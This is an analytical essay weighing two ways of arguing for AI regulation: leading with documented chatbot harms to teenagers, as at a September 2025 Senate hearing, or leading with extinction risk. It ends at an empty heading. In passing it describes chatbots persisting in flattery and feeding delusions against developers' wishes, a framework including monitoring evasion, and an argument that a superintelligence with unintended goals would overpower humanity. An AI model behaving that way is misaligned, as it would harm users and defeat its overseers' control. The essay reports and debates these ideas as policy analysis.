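# Leading with chatbot harms or with extinction risk in the case for AI regulation

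## The September 2025 hearing and the two ways of arguing for AI regulation

People who want governments to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about which danger to raise first. Some use the concrete-harms frame, opening with injuries already reported, such as harm to teenagers who used chatbots. Others use the extinction frame, opening with the possibility that advanced AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity. Even an advocate who believes in both dangers has to choose which to raise first, because a leaflet or a five-minute testimony has room for only one opening.

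On 16 September 2025, three parents told a US Senate subcommittee that chatbots had harmed their sons, two of whom had died. On the same day, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for treating advanced AI as a threat to everyone alive.

### The hearing

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, chairs the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism, and Richard Durbin of Illinois is its senior Democrat. Their session on chatbots lasted just over 90 minutes. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, described it as US lawmakers' first major hearing on chatbot safety. Hawley said he had invited Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and other company representatives, but none came.

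Matthew Raine's son Adam died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16. In his written statement, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (Raine, 2025), he alleged that ChatGPT, OpenAI's general-purpose chatbot, began as Adam's homework helper and became a confidant and then a "suicide coach". By the family's count, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did. Raine also accused OpenAI of compressing months of safety testing for GPT-4o, the model Adam used, into one week to beat a competitor to market.

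Megan Garcia, a lawyer from Orlando, lost her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, to suicide in 2024. Sewell had used Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters. Garcia alleged that its chatbots groomed him sexually, posed as romantic partners and as a licensed psychotherapist, and never told him to seek human help when he confided suicidal thoughts. She has sued the company, its founders and Google.

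The third parent, a mother from East Texas, testified as "Jane Doe" and told her story publicly for the first time. Her son, who has autism, is alive and was in residential treatment at the time of the hearing. She alleged that Character.AI's chatbots had exposed him to sexual exploitation, encouraged him to hurt himself and turned him against his parents and their church. She said that the family had set screen-time limits and parental controls, and that he had no social media accounts.

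No court had yet decided whether a chatbot caused any of this. The chat logs the parents quoted are fairly direct evidence of what the software produced, but the parents had to infer that this output led to a death or a breakdown, based on how their sons changed over the same months.

The other two witnesses spoke for organisations. One was Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media and technology for families. *Written Testimony of Robbie Torney* (Torney, 2025) reported a national survey in which 72% of teenagers had used AI companions, meaning chatbots used for friendship, romance or emotional support. Only 37% of parents whose teenagers used AI knew about it. Common Sense had also tested Meta's chatbot with accounts posing as 14-year-olds. When the testers' messages plainly concerned suicide or self-harm, the chatbot responded appropriately in about one conversation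 in five. Neither the survey nor the tests measured how often chatbots harm teenagers.

Mitch Prinstein, chief of psychology at the American Psychological Association, based his argument on developmental research. He told the senators that adolescents are unusually sensitive to social approval and that a chatbot that agrees with everything deprives them of practice handling disagreement. He conceded that long-term studies of AI do not exist yet, but did not think Congress should wait for them.

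### What the witnesses asked for

Doe wanted a children's online safety law, with safety testing and third-party certification of AI products before release. She said Character.AI had forced her own case into private arbitration, so she also wanted families to keep the right to sue in open court. Garcia asked Congress to make companies release their internal research and to keep under-18s off chatbots through proper age verification.

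In his prepared statement, Raine asked only that OpenAI guarantee that ChatGPT is safe or withdraw GPT-4o. In October, answering senators' written questions in *Questions for the Record*, Raine (2025) urged Congress to enforce transparency, mandate safety testing, impose real penalties and call OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to testify.

Torney made four recommendations:

- age checks, with limits on companion chatbots for under-18s
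- legal liability for companies whose systems harm children
- mandatory safety testing and public reporting of failures
- no federal interference with the states' own AI policies

In his later answers in *Questions for the Record*, Torney (2025) added calls for independent audits before a company launches features for young people and for incident reports to regulators. He also asked for legal protection for outside researchers, pointing out that Common Sense's own tests technically break the terms of service of virtually every major platform it evaluates.

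The psychologist, Prinstein (2025), made the longest list of requests. In *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, he asked Congress to ban chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and to require constant reminders that the user is talking to a machine. He also asked for privacy legislation, research funding, and independent pre-release testing of any system that minors might use.

Most of these measures would do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. A reminder that a chatbot is not human protects a lonely teenager but does not help keep a far more capable system under its operators' control. Testing before release, outside audits and incident reporting could become shared safeguards, meaning legal duties that reduce both everyday and catastrophic harms, but this would depend largely on how the duties were drafted. Prinstein wanted tests for damage to psychological and social development, and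 those tests alone would not show whether the same model can help someone build a biological weapon.

There was also agreement about federal preemption, in which a national law or rule overrides state laws on the same subject. Senator Amy Klobuchar asked whether anyone thought it was a good idea to stop the states from regulating AI. Garcia and Raine said no, and no witness said yes. A broad federal ban on state AI regulation would override state rules for both children's chatbots and frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and the companies that train them. People who care about only one of these areas therefore have a reason to oppose the ban together.

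*Age, content restrictions could be coming next for AI chatbots*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, described growing common ground of this sort between advocates of children's online safety and people who work on AI safety, and pointed to the witnesses' support for safety testing. That is agreement on a regulatory tool, and it leaves open which danger the tool is meant to address.

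### How the companies responded

On the morning of the hearing, before the witnesses testified, Altman (2025) wrote in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* that some of OpenAI's principles were in conflict. A companion post, OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025), put teenagers' safety ahead of privacy and freedom. According to Fortune (2025), the company pledged to try to detect users under 18 and to let parents set "blackout hours" when a teenager could not use ChatGPT. Child advocacy groups called this insufficient. Hawley held up Altman's post during the hearing and said the companies could not be trusted.

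After the hearing, Character.AI issued a statement offering sympathy to the families. Two days later, Senator Josh Hawley demanded internal communications about chatbot policy from Character.AI, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Snap (Hawley, *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies*, 2025).

Before anyone testified, one of the leading AI companies had already promised product changes in response to the parents' cases. The changes were voluntary and concerned teenagers.

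### What nobody mentioned

In the official transcript of the Senate Judiciary Committee hearing *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), none of the witnesses or the seven senators present refers to human extinction, superintelligence or loss of control over AI.

A few passages resemble the extinction-risk argument only in wording. Prinstein spoke of "a crisis for our species", meaning that children were replacing human relationships with artificial ones. In his written statement, he went further towards describing a society-wide danger, warning that convincing fakes erode the shared sense of what is real and that this should count as a matter of national security. In the October answers, Torney called the stakes "existential for kids", referring to how children learn and form an identity.

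Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, came closest in substance. He said he and Hawley had worked on a comprehensive framework for overseeing AI because of its "whole range of dangers and risks". But he said that what the parents had described "demands action on its own as a separate issue".

Several speakers also stressed that their subject was not speculative. Torney wrote that chatbots were "not a theoretical problem". Raine told senators in October that this was not an abstract policy issue. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, quoted an unnamed Meta spokesman who had dismissed reports of sexual conversations with minors as hypothetical, and answered that ruining a child's life is not hypothetical. They were replying to companies, and nobody in the room was arguing for regulation on the basis of extinction risk. Still, an audience that learns to rank documented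 harm above hypothetical harm has a reason to give that argument less weight.

### The extinction frame

The best-known short version of that frame is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published in May 2023. Its signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern machine learning, and the heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. Raine would single out OpenAI's head, Altman, two years later. The statement gives no mechanism, probability or policy, which made it easy for people who agreed on little else to sign.

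Yudkowsky and Soares give the reasoning missing from that sentence. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that has long studied how advanced AI could go wrong. They argue that engineers build an AI by running a training process that adjusts an enormous number of internal values until the outputs look right, rather than by writing its behaviour line by line. The engineers cannot inspect those values to find out what goals, if any, the AI has. Yudkowsky and Soares expect those goals to differ from the ones the developers wanted. A superintelligence, meaning an AI better than humans at almost every mental task, would then pursue aims that don't include human survival. It would compete with people for the resources they live on, and it would win. They conclude that governments should agree to stop anyone from building such a system.

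Each step has its critics, and the inference from unknown goals to lethal ones is among the most disputed. But in choosing between this argument and the one made at the hearing, the important difference is the remedy. Doe compared AI safeguards to seat belts, which made cars safer "without stopping innovation". Seat belts came after many crashes, so regulators could count the deaths, work out their causes and change the design. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligence doesn't allow this, because the first serious failure would leave nobody alive to learn from it.

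Raine had criticised a related idea, Altman's view that companies should release AI systems and gather feedback "while the stakes are relatively low". Raine asked for whom they were low. A bereaved father and a theorist of extinction can both reject this approach, the father because people have already been harmed and the theorist because a later failure might cause extinction.

### Four questions

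Disputes over which frame to lead with often run together four questions, and a good answer to one settles none of the others.

A message can move people by changing what they think, by raising the issue's salience (how high it ranks among the problems they consider important), or by mobilising them to sign a petition or contact a representative. Durbin told the hearing how parents' testimony had affected senators in the past: "what was an issue far away came close to home". This is one politician's account of colleagues who had met grieving families in person, and a voter who reads a paragraph online may react differently.

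Leading with chatbot harms can win support from both parties, but that support does not guarantee a law. Conservatives and liberals on the subcommittee were eager to agree with each other, and Fox News' *Mother pushes for online safety after son dies by suicide* credited families' testimony with a later chatbot bill's unanimous passage through committee. Blumenthal recalled, however, that the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill about social media, had passed the Senate by 91 votes to 3 and then died in the House, where he said the technology companies had blocked it.

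Wins on chatbot harms might not reduce catastrophic risk, the risk of mass death or loss of human control. A campaign could move millions of people and pass a strict age limit for companion chatbots without changing how frontier models are trained. That would be a success for the parents, but anyone who had backed the campaign to prevent a catastrophe would have gained at most allies and experience.

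Critics of the extinction frame were the first to argue that leading with one danger distracts from the other. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale technological risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written an influential paper on the harms of language models, replied that the letter focused on hypothetical risks and ignored existing harms, such as the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power. In June 2023, after the one-sentence statement appeared, the journal *Nature* published an editorial with a similar complaint about talk of an AI doomsday.

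Some people who worry mainly about catastrophe now make the same criticism of leading with concrete harms. They fear that chatbot cases will take up the little time legislators give to AI, and that a legislator who has voted for age checks will think AI safety has been dealt with.

Both versions of the charge depend on the premise that attention to one danger from AI reduces the attention available for another. If concern about one spreads to the other instead, both versions fail. The hearing provides a little evidence for each possibility. Hawley and Blumenthal had worked on both chatbots and a general framework for AI, but when the parents were in the room, Blumenthal asked for chatbots to be handled separately.

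## Arguments over whether child-safety campaigns help or hinder work on catastrophic risk

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, analyse the older form of the distraction charge, that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. They reconstruct it as an argument with two premises. The first is that such talk increases investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate, keeps public discussion focused on the future and leads politicians to write laws for systems that do not exist yet. The second is that anything with those effects distracts from the harms AI causes today.

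They find little support for either premise. The success of ChatGPT explains the investment boom more simply than warnings of extinction do. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, so at least one prominent politician had not neglected the present. Interest in AI ethics held steady or grew while extinction was in the news. Swoboda and colleagues still allow for some trade-offs, because work on biased training data, for instance, may do nothing about extinction. (One of the seven, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter.)

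This only partly answers the opposite charge, that campaigns about present harms draw attention away from catastrophic risk. Public attention may well grow to cover both, whichever is raised first. But present harms have victims who can testify, and catastrophic risk has none yet, so the fact that present harms kept their place in the debate doesn't show that catastrophic risk would. Newsom's decisions are consistent with the worry, since the bills about present harms became law and the bill about catastrophe did not. Legislative time is also scarcer than public attention, so the effect on catastrophic-risk work depends heavily on what child-safety campaigners ask for.

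### Safeguards that serve both purposes

Parents can get AI companies placed under duties that people worried about catastrophe could not secure alone. If some of those duties protect against both chatbot harms and catastrophe, a child-safety campaign also reduces catastrophic risk, whatever its supporters think about extinction.

Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks*, from late 2025, draws on two child-safety experts to make its case. Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media compared AI models to car seats, which manufacturers must test before selling them. His organisation had lobbied for a California bill that originally required a safety audit of AI models. Sonia Livingstone, a social psychologist at the London School of Economics, prefers regulating how companies build a product to regulating each harm after it appears, because rules on the process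 can cover risks nobody has thought of yet. She added that adults fall for a chatbot's flattery too.

The difficulty, as with the tests Prinstein proposed, is that a test finds only what the tester looks for. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) divides the risk of losing control of an AI into three parts that researchers can measure separately:

- misaligned motive, meaning that the model pursues objectives its developers did not intend
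- harm-enabling capability, such as acting for long periods without a human, attacking computer systems or helping with biological weapons
- monitoring evasion, meaning that the model can keep up the behaviour despite attempts to watch and stop it

A child-safety audit might turn up unintended objectives, but it would have no reason to measure dangerous capabilities or evasion. Work on child safety and work on catastrophic risk could therefore share an auditor with a legal right of access, an office that receives incident reports and a power to delay a release, but someone would still have to win support for adding tests for catastrophic risk. Even if everyday worries can create "policy demand" for structural measures, as *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) suggests, that demand would not determine what a regulator tests for.

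Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, told Transformer he was glad that policymakers take child safety seriously. But he feared that separate laws, each addressing a different risk in a different way, would leave companies with conflicting rules and gaps between them. He would start with federal rules requiring frontier AI companies to disclose their safety and security practices and submit them to outside audits, and would address risks to children within that framework.

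One broad federal law would be tidier than a patchwork of narrow state laws, but that is a reason to reject the state laws only if Congress is likely to pass the broad one. A later federal law could also incorporate them. The patchwork does the most damage if companies use the confusion it creates to argue for overriding state laws while putting little in their place.

### Whether narrow laws widen

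A law might also start narrow and grow. *Money wins quiet fights but votes win louder ones*, a 2026 forum post by a technology company founder new to AI safety, argues that a death people can picture forces a legislature to act. In this account, the legislature sets up a regulator whose powers ministers can extend, public support protects the regulator from industry, and over time its powers cover dangers nobody had in mind at the start.

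The founder's main example is Britain's Online Safety Act. After the death of Molly Russell, a teenager, her father spoke publicly about the harmful material that Instagram's algorithm had shown her, and a coroner found that online content had contributed to her death. The debate moved from harmful posts to platform design. The Act covers far more than the case that prompted it, and Ofcom, the regulator, can extend its codes without a new law. In 2026 the government brought AI chatbots under the Act after people used the chatbot Grok to make fake intimate images. The Act has survived a repeal petition with more than half a million signatures, a court challenge from Wikipedia and accusations of censorship from the party Reform UK.

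This is decent evidence that child-safety laws last, but weaker evidence that they expand to cover catastrophic risk. Every extension the founder describes concerns online content or children's access to services, not whether a company can keep control of a powerful model. The founder also acknowledges that the United States has no comparable Act or regulator to build on. The examples are mostly successes, though the post does mention American gun control, where repeated massacres and sustained protest produced no comparable federal law. *Money wins quiet fights but votes win louder ones* calls the overlap with frontier governance its "least proven" claim.

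### Is there one failure behind both dangers?

A more ambitious argument treats chatbot harms as evidence about catastrophic risk. Its fullest version is *AI-Induced Psychosis*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, which Yudkowsky and Soares wrote in August 2025 to accompany their book. In outline:

1. Developers did not want their chatbots to feed delusions, and they tried to stop it.
2. They failed, because nobody knows how to train an AI to have exactly the aims its developer chose.
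3. Developers are using the same methods to build far more capable systems.
4. Nobody should therefore trust developers who cannot control a chatbot to control those systems.

Yudkowsky and Soares cite chatbot harms as evidence that a model's behaviour can persist against its developers' wishes. They say explicitly that they are not arguing from small harms now to bigger harms later. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o noticeably more flattering. Within three days the company had changed the model's standing instructions to tell it to avoid flattery, but users were still documenting the problem in August. Models could also explain how to avoid worsening someone's psychosis and then do the opposite in a long conversation. Soares has drawn the same lesson from Adam Raine's death, arguing that ChatGPT's creators did not want or intend what it did.

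The second premise is the doubtful one, because a company may fail to stop a behaviour that it could have stopped with more effort. The Raine family's case alleges something close to this. Their lawyers say they will prove that OpenAI rushed its chatbot to market for profit, as Arshad (2025) reported in *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*. Models from different companies also vary widely in how they respond to users with delusions, which suggests that effort makes some difference.

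*What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) associates relational and social harms strongly with chatbots built on large language models, and not at all with AI made for a specific task. If these harms come from the chatbot acting as a tireless, agreeable companion, a company can change how it behaves, for example by ending romantic role play with minors or referring suicidal users to a human. Those changes would do nothing about a system that attacks computer networks without chatting with anyone.

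*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* describes three parts of loss of control, and the teenagers' cases show at most one of them, an unintended objective. The chatbot needed no skill at hacking or weapons design to encourage a suicidal boy, and the harm did not depend on it evading its developer's monitoring.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for caution. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Losing control at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one, according to the paper, and one group can be in control of a situation in which another has lost it. On that definition, a family can lose control of a child's welfare while the company that runs the chatbot still meets its commercial goals. Chin and colleagues stress that people can lose some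 control to AI far below superintelligence, but such losses don't tell us whether humanity would lose control of a superintelligence.

There is also a problem with using chatbot harms as evidence of extinction risk. Yudkowsky and Soares expect companies to suppress most of the psychosis cases eventually, without removing the cause of the strange behaviour. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 gave flattering replies in under 6% of tests designed to provoke them, down from 14.5%. If continued failures support the argument but fixes don't count against it, further chatbot cases can't settle much. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that unintended behaviour has already appeared in a product with nearly 200 million daily users, and that this is what matters. That is a fair point about how poorly developers predict their models, but it is far from showing that a more capable model would be lethal.

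A modest version of the argument still holds. If OpenAI did cut short its safety tests to beat a competitor, as Raine alleged, that is evidence of how companies behave under commercial pressure, and the pressure will be at least as strong when the models are more dangerous. This holds even if every chatbot harm has an easy technical fix. But it supports compulsory testing and liability, the remedies the parents asked for. The case for the ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want also depends on the claim that nobody could build superintelligence safely, even if they took their time.

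### Leicht's case against narrow fixes and broad movements

Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, published the most developed case against relying on child-safety campaigns in a series of essays around the time of the hearing. In *AI & Child Safety*, he calls the political moment promising and says he would welcome a wider debate about AI if child safety leads to one, but he objects to using the moment for age gates and parental controls.

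Leicht argues that such measures fail and then make further action harder. Children lie about their age, open new accounts or wear their parents down, and others move to services with fewer safeguards. He too cites the Online Safety Act, noting that downloads of VPNs, which disguise a user's location, surged after its age checks began. Once a weak rule is in force, a company can respond to the next death by saying that the system worked and the child or the parents got around it. Meanwhile, the most shocking cases become rarer and legislators lose interest in what Leicht sees as the larger problem, the growing power of AI systems to persuade everyone who uses them.

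Doe's testimony gives this some support, since her family had already set parental controls. But Leicht shows that some children get past age gates, not that the gates protect nobody. He also predicts that cases like Adam Raine's will keep coming, and if he is right, legislators will have more than one chance to act. A law that stopped chatbots from manipulating adults would address much of his complaint, which isn't mainly about extinction, and could still leave catastrophic risk unchanged.

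A week later, Leicht argued in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making* that public anger about children does not make frontier policy more likely. Opposition to a ban on state AI laws united child-safety groups, unions and people worried about catastrophe, but they have much less reason to support one another's proposals. A child-safety group that can get a bill about children doesn't need a clause about frontier models, and when a bill is close to passing, its sponsors cut whatever has the weakest backing. Leicht expected Leading the Future, an industry political fund that started with $100 million, to target the frontier-model clauses, because it could get one paragraph removed from a popular child-safety bill more easily than it could defeat the bill.

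Leicht therefore proposed a trade in which people worried about catastrophe would accept federal preemption of many state AI laws in return for a narrow federal law on frontier safety, preferably before the November 2026 midterm elections. Families would be among those who lose from this trade. No witness at the hearing wanted Congress to stop the states from regulating AI. Frontier advocates could lose their allies by proposing the trade, even if the federal law never passed. Leicht accepts that risk because he doubts the alliance will achieve much for them.

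Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First draws the opposite conclusion from the same imbalance of power. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (April 2026), McCoy says the cause will never match the industry's money and influence unless it allies with groups that have power of their own. By McCoy's reasoning, advocates with no allies would have trouble getting the clause into the bill in the first place, though Leicht's prediction about deleted clauses may still be right.

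Leicht's third worry, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, is that other causes could capture a mass movement for AI safety. Leicht argues that such a movement needs simple demands that stay the same, whereas useful frontier policy changes with the technology. Road safety campaigners can count deaths and move on from seat belts to speed limits, but nobody can see the risk of extinction fall. Without such a measure, a movement drifts towards related causes with more supporters, such as jobs, the environment or dislike of large technology companies.

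Transformer quotes two people who would take that chance. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network and says extinction is his main concern, thinks advocates have to take "side roads" through parents and opponents of data centres. McCoy calls harms to children and jobs symptoms of a disease, which he describes as unaccountable investors and executives gathering power. His diagnosis rather supports Leicht, though, because Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would kill everyone no matter who owned it, so a movement against concentrated corporate power could win without solving their problem. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 post, similarly complains that legislators have begun to pay attention to AI but are "still worried about the wrong risks".

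Leicht instead favours small organisations that each speak for a real constituency. His example is Encode, a youth advocacy group that made progress by working on legislation against child sexual abuse material. He therefore wants groups with narrow constituencies to seek broad remedies, and a parents' organisation that demanded independent testing of every model would fit his advice quite well.

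### Honesty about motives

Some critics object to how campaigners choose their message. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng says he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. He criticises organisations that survey the public to find whatever will turn people against AI, and asks whether a campaigner's position is consistent or changes with whatever might sway the public that month. In *On AI and Children* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026), the policy analyst Dean Ball makes the related charge that some people fighting a broader war on AI treat child safety as a "useful entry point".

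An advocate can reply that both concerns are sincere. Someone may believe both that chatbots harm children and that advanced AI could kill everyone, and may start with the concern the audience is more willing to hear. Testing which true statements persuade people doesn't make those statements less true. Ng himself says that children's welfare deserves serious attention.

The reply fails if the advocate privately thinks the evidence on chatbots is weak, supports an age limit without expecting it to protect anyone, or hides from the parents that their cause is a bargaining chip. Such concealment could happen under Leicht's preemption trade. Leicht suggests that organisations tied to the coalition could voice "mild alibi reservations" about the deal in public while letting congressional offices know they would not fight it. A parent who had campaigned beside them to protect state laws would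 have good reason to feel used.

One check on advocates is whether they would still support a child-safety measure that did nothing to reduce catastrophic risk. *Money wins quiet fights but votes win louder ones* passes this check because it says safer products for children would be worth having anyway. Sherman is also open about what he fears most.

In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares gives four reasons for people who fear extinction to say so first. Listeners notice when a speaker argues from a concern the speaker considers secondary. In his experience, officials have responded better to plain talk about superintelligence than to substitute arguments. The remedies for lesser problems mostly don't address superintelligence, although he grants some overlap. And there may not be time to introduce the public to the subject in stages.

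Soares's evidence comes largely from private conversations, which makes it hard to check. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, written for MIRI, which he heads, he reports that five of seven national security professionals he and Yudkowsky approached strongly praised their book. Most elected officials declined to comment, he says, and no member of Congress who praised it privately would do so publicly. After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a friend of Soares who had helped draft the bill thought a milder version might have passed, while Soares thought that asking for annual reports to prevent extinction had looked "fishy". He concedes that the veto could not show which of them was right.

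His honesty argument applies to people who fear extinction but talk about something else. It gives Garcia or Raine no reason to change their testimony, and people who want regulation but think extinction is unlikely can't honestly lead with extinction risk.

### What each side should expect to see

The two sides disagree about events that anyone can check.

| What to watch | If child-safety campaigns help | If they hinder |
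|---|---|---|
| Content of new laws | Testing, audit and reporting duties cover models for all users and include catastrophic risks | Age checks, parental controls and warnings cover companion chatbots only |
| Final negotiations | Child-safety groups insist on keeping frontier clauses | Sponsors cut those clauses and the groups accept the bill |
| Later changes | Regulators or legislators extend child-safety laws to frontier models | Extensions stay within online content and children's access |
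| Legislators' next steps | Sponsors of chatbot bills go on to sponsor frontier bills | Sponsors move on to other subjects |
| Public opinion | People alarmed by chatbot harms also worry more about loss of control | Their concern stays with children, or their worry about catastrophe falls |

Good evidence that child-safety campaigns help pass frontier AI laws would be a legislator who changed position on frontier AI after meeting parents from the campaign, or a frontier clause that survived because a child-safety group refused to drop it. A frontier law passing in the same year as a chatbot law would be weaker evidence, because a separate campaign may have won it.

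The argument from a single failure needs a different test. If product design is the cause, improvements should last at companies that redesign their chatbots. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, new kinds of unwanted behaviour should keep appearing as developers suppress the old ones, including in systems that nobody uses for companionship. A fall in harmful conversations would not show which explanation is right, because both sides expect companies to achieve that.

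## What surveys and message experiments found

Someone can worry about AI but rank it well below the cost of living and never sign a petition about it. Researchers therefore need to measure concern, salience and mobilisation separately, and a result about one is weak evidence about the others.

### The messages Americans said would move them

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* reports a survey of 1,063 Americans conducted on 20 and 21 October 2025, five weeks after the Senate hearing. The survey tested which messages about AI would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. It used 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Jobs scored highest on average, children also scored well, and existential risk came last.

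The researchers used best-worst scaling. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and picked the most and least compelling. Each message therefore appeared about 3.3 times per person and about 3,540 times across the whole sample.

The simplest way to score a message is to subtract the number of times people picked it as worst from the number of times they picked it as best, then divide by the number of times it was shown. In an invented example, a message about jobs is shown 3,540 times and picked as best 1,200 times and as worst 492 times. Its score is 708 divided by 3,540, or +0.20. A message about extinction with the best and worst counts reversed would score −0.20. If everyone picked at random, each message would be picked as best about 885 times and as worst about 885 times, for a score of about zero.

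This method stops people from calling everything important, and it suits an advocate who can use only one opening. But every question produces one best pick and one worst pick, so the scores average about zero and one message can rise only if others fall. One theme would have come first and another last even if all 18 messages had prompted people to call their senators, or if none had moved anybody.

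Survey respondents also didn't have to sign or send anything, and people can choose a message as "most compelling" without taking political action. That matters for the jobs result because, in focus groups, people cared deeply about losing work to AI but rarely connected it with politics. They thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position.

Because each theme had only three messages, one weak message can also lower a theme's average substantially. The mental health theme would have averaged zero without a message about an AI therapist who made the speaker doubt what was real, which pulled the average down. The messages about children varied least, so that theme depended less on wording than the others. Non-parents ranked the children theme second, and people over 65 with adult children responded especially strongly to both children and jobs. This is decent evidence for talking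 about teenagers in a campaign about chatbots, but much weaker evidence for talking about adults who develop delusions.

Messages about existential risk ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, though they came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did somewhat better, particularly with Trump voters and the oldest respondents. The survey therefore doesn't show that every message about catastrophic risk fails, since a weapon built with AI's help could also cause mass death.

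Two of the paper's four authors, Philip Trippenbach and Isabella Scala, work at the Seismic Foundation, which researches how to engage the public on AI risk. Jai Bhambra works at the campaign agency Blue State, and Rowan Emslie at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They want a mass campaign for AI regulation, so their paper is close to the kind of message testing Andrew Ng objects to. They also think the risk of extinction is real, so they had no obvious reason to want that theme to fail, although Seismic had already published a report focused on everyday concerns.

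The paper offers three explanations for the failure: people push away reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage poorly with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. It acknowledges that it infers all three from research on other subjects and has no direct experimental evidence that they apply to AI.

Some evidence points the other way. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment with stories written in 2023, in which the most compelling story was set in a hypothetical future and had an identifiable victim. The lack of such a victim may therefore weaken extinction messages more than their focus on the future does. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a talk and discussion at Harvard. Their median estimate of the risk, if development continued unimpeded, rose from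 50% to 70%, and estimates changed more among people who had known less about the subject. The audience did not reject the argument when they had time to hear it, but they had chosen to attend an event on AI risk and already considered the risk high, so their responses are weak evidence of how voters would react to one sentence on a leaflet.

### What made British participants readier to act

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, ran a randomised trial to find out which harms move people from concern to action. According to the lab's account, published by ZNetwork, the trial had 3,467 participants and tested 11 arguments, including environmental damage, job losses, biased algorithms, surveillance and human extinction. Environmental damage was the strongest predictor of willingness to act, and extinction came last. Because the lab assigned arguments at random,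 the trial gives better evidence than an ordinary poll that the arguments caused the differences in willingness.

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, the technology founder's forum post that opens with the line "Money wins quiet fights but votes win louder ones", adds that the participants were British adults and that the lab registered its plan in advance. It gives these scores on an index of willingness to act:

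| Argument | Score |
|---|---|
| Environmental harm | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Harm to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

Neither account explains how the lab built the index, but a top score of exactly 100 suggests that it set the strongest argument at 100 and measured the rest against it. A score of 14 does not mean that 14% of people were willing to act. If the index is relative and zero means no effect, the extinction argument had about a seventh of the effect of the environmental one. That gap could be wide or trivial, depending on how much the environmental argument moved people.

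The trial also offered a real petition for AI regulation, and over a quarter of participants had signed it by the end. This is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring mobilisation. Neither account breaks the signatures down by argument, so they don't show whether people who read about the environment signed more often than those who read about extinction. If the lab split its participants evenly among the arguments, about 315 people read each one. With groups of that size, a gap of less than about seven percentage points between two arguments could easily be due to chance.

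The trial seems not to have tested a message about harm to children. The forum post lists children and AI companions among the topics the trial did not cover, and the lab's article does not include children among the harms it names. Harm to relationships is a poor substitute, since a lonely adult with a chatbot partner is a very different case from Adam Raine. A message about children might have scored well, because the post reports that anger about child safety surged in participants' open-ended answers during the week when the scandal over Grok's fake intimate images was at its peak. The trial is therefore evidence against leading with extinction, but it doesn't test leading with harm to children, the alternative that the parents at the hearing represent.

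Anger was the emotion most closely tied to action, ahead of fear and anxiety. The forum post calls it the only emotion that predicted action. But the lab could randomise only the arguments, and people already inclined to protest may get angry more easily. If so, making a calm person angry would not turn them into a campaigner. Before running the trial, the lab had written in Waging Nonviolence (2025) that anger was a key ingredient of movements.

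The lab's funding may also be relevant. Its Manifund proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, lists the Climate Emergency Fund among its recent funders. According to the ZNetwork article, which urges other foundations to follow, that fund has since moved more than a third of its 2026 grants to groups organising around data centres and AI. This is no reason to dismiss the result, especially if the lab preregistered its analysis. An independent Gallup poll is also consistent with the result. It found that 71% of Americans would oppose a data centre in their area, compared with 53% for a nuclear power plant, and that opponents of data centres most often gave environmental reasons.

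The two studies had similar results at the bottom of their rankings but differed on jobs, which came first in the American survey and well behind the environment in the British trial. The American survey did not include the environment as a theme. It also asked people to compare messages, while the trial measured how ready they were to act after reading an argument. The focus groups had already suggested that worry about work often doesn't lead to political engagement.

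### Concern is high and salience is low

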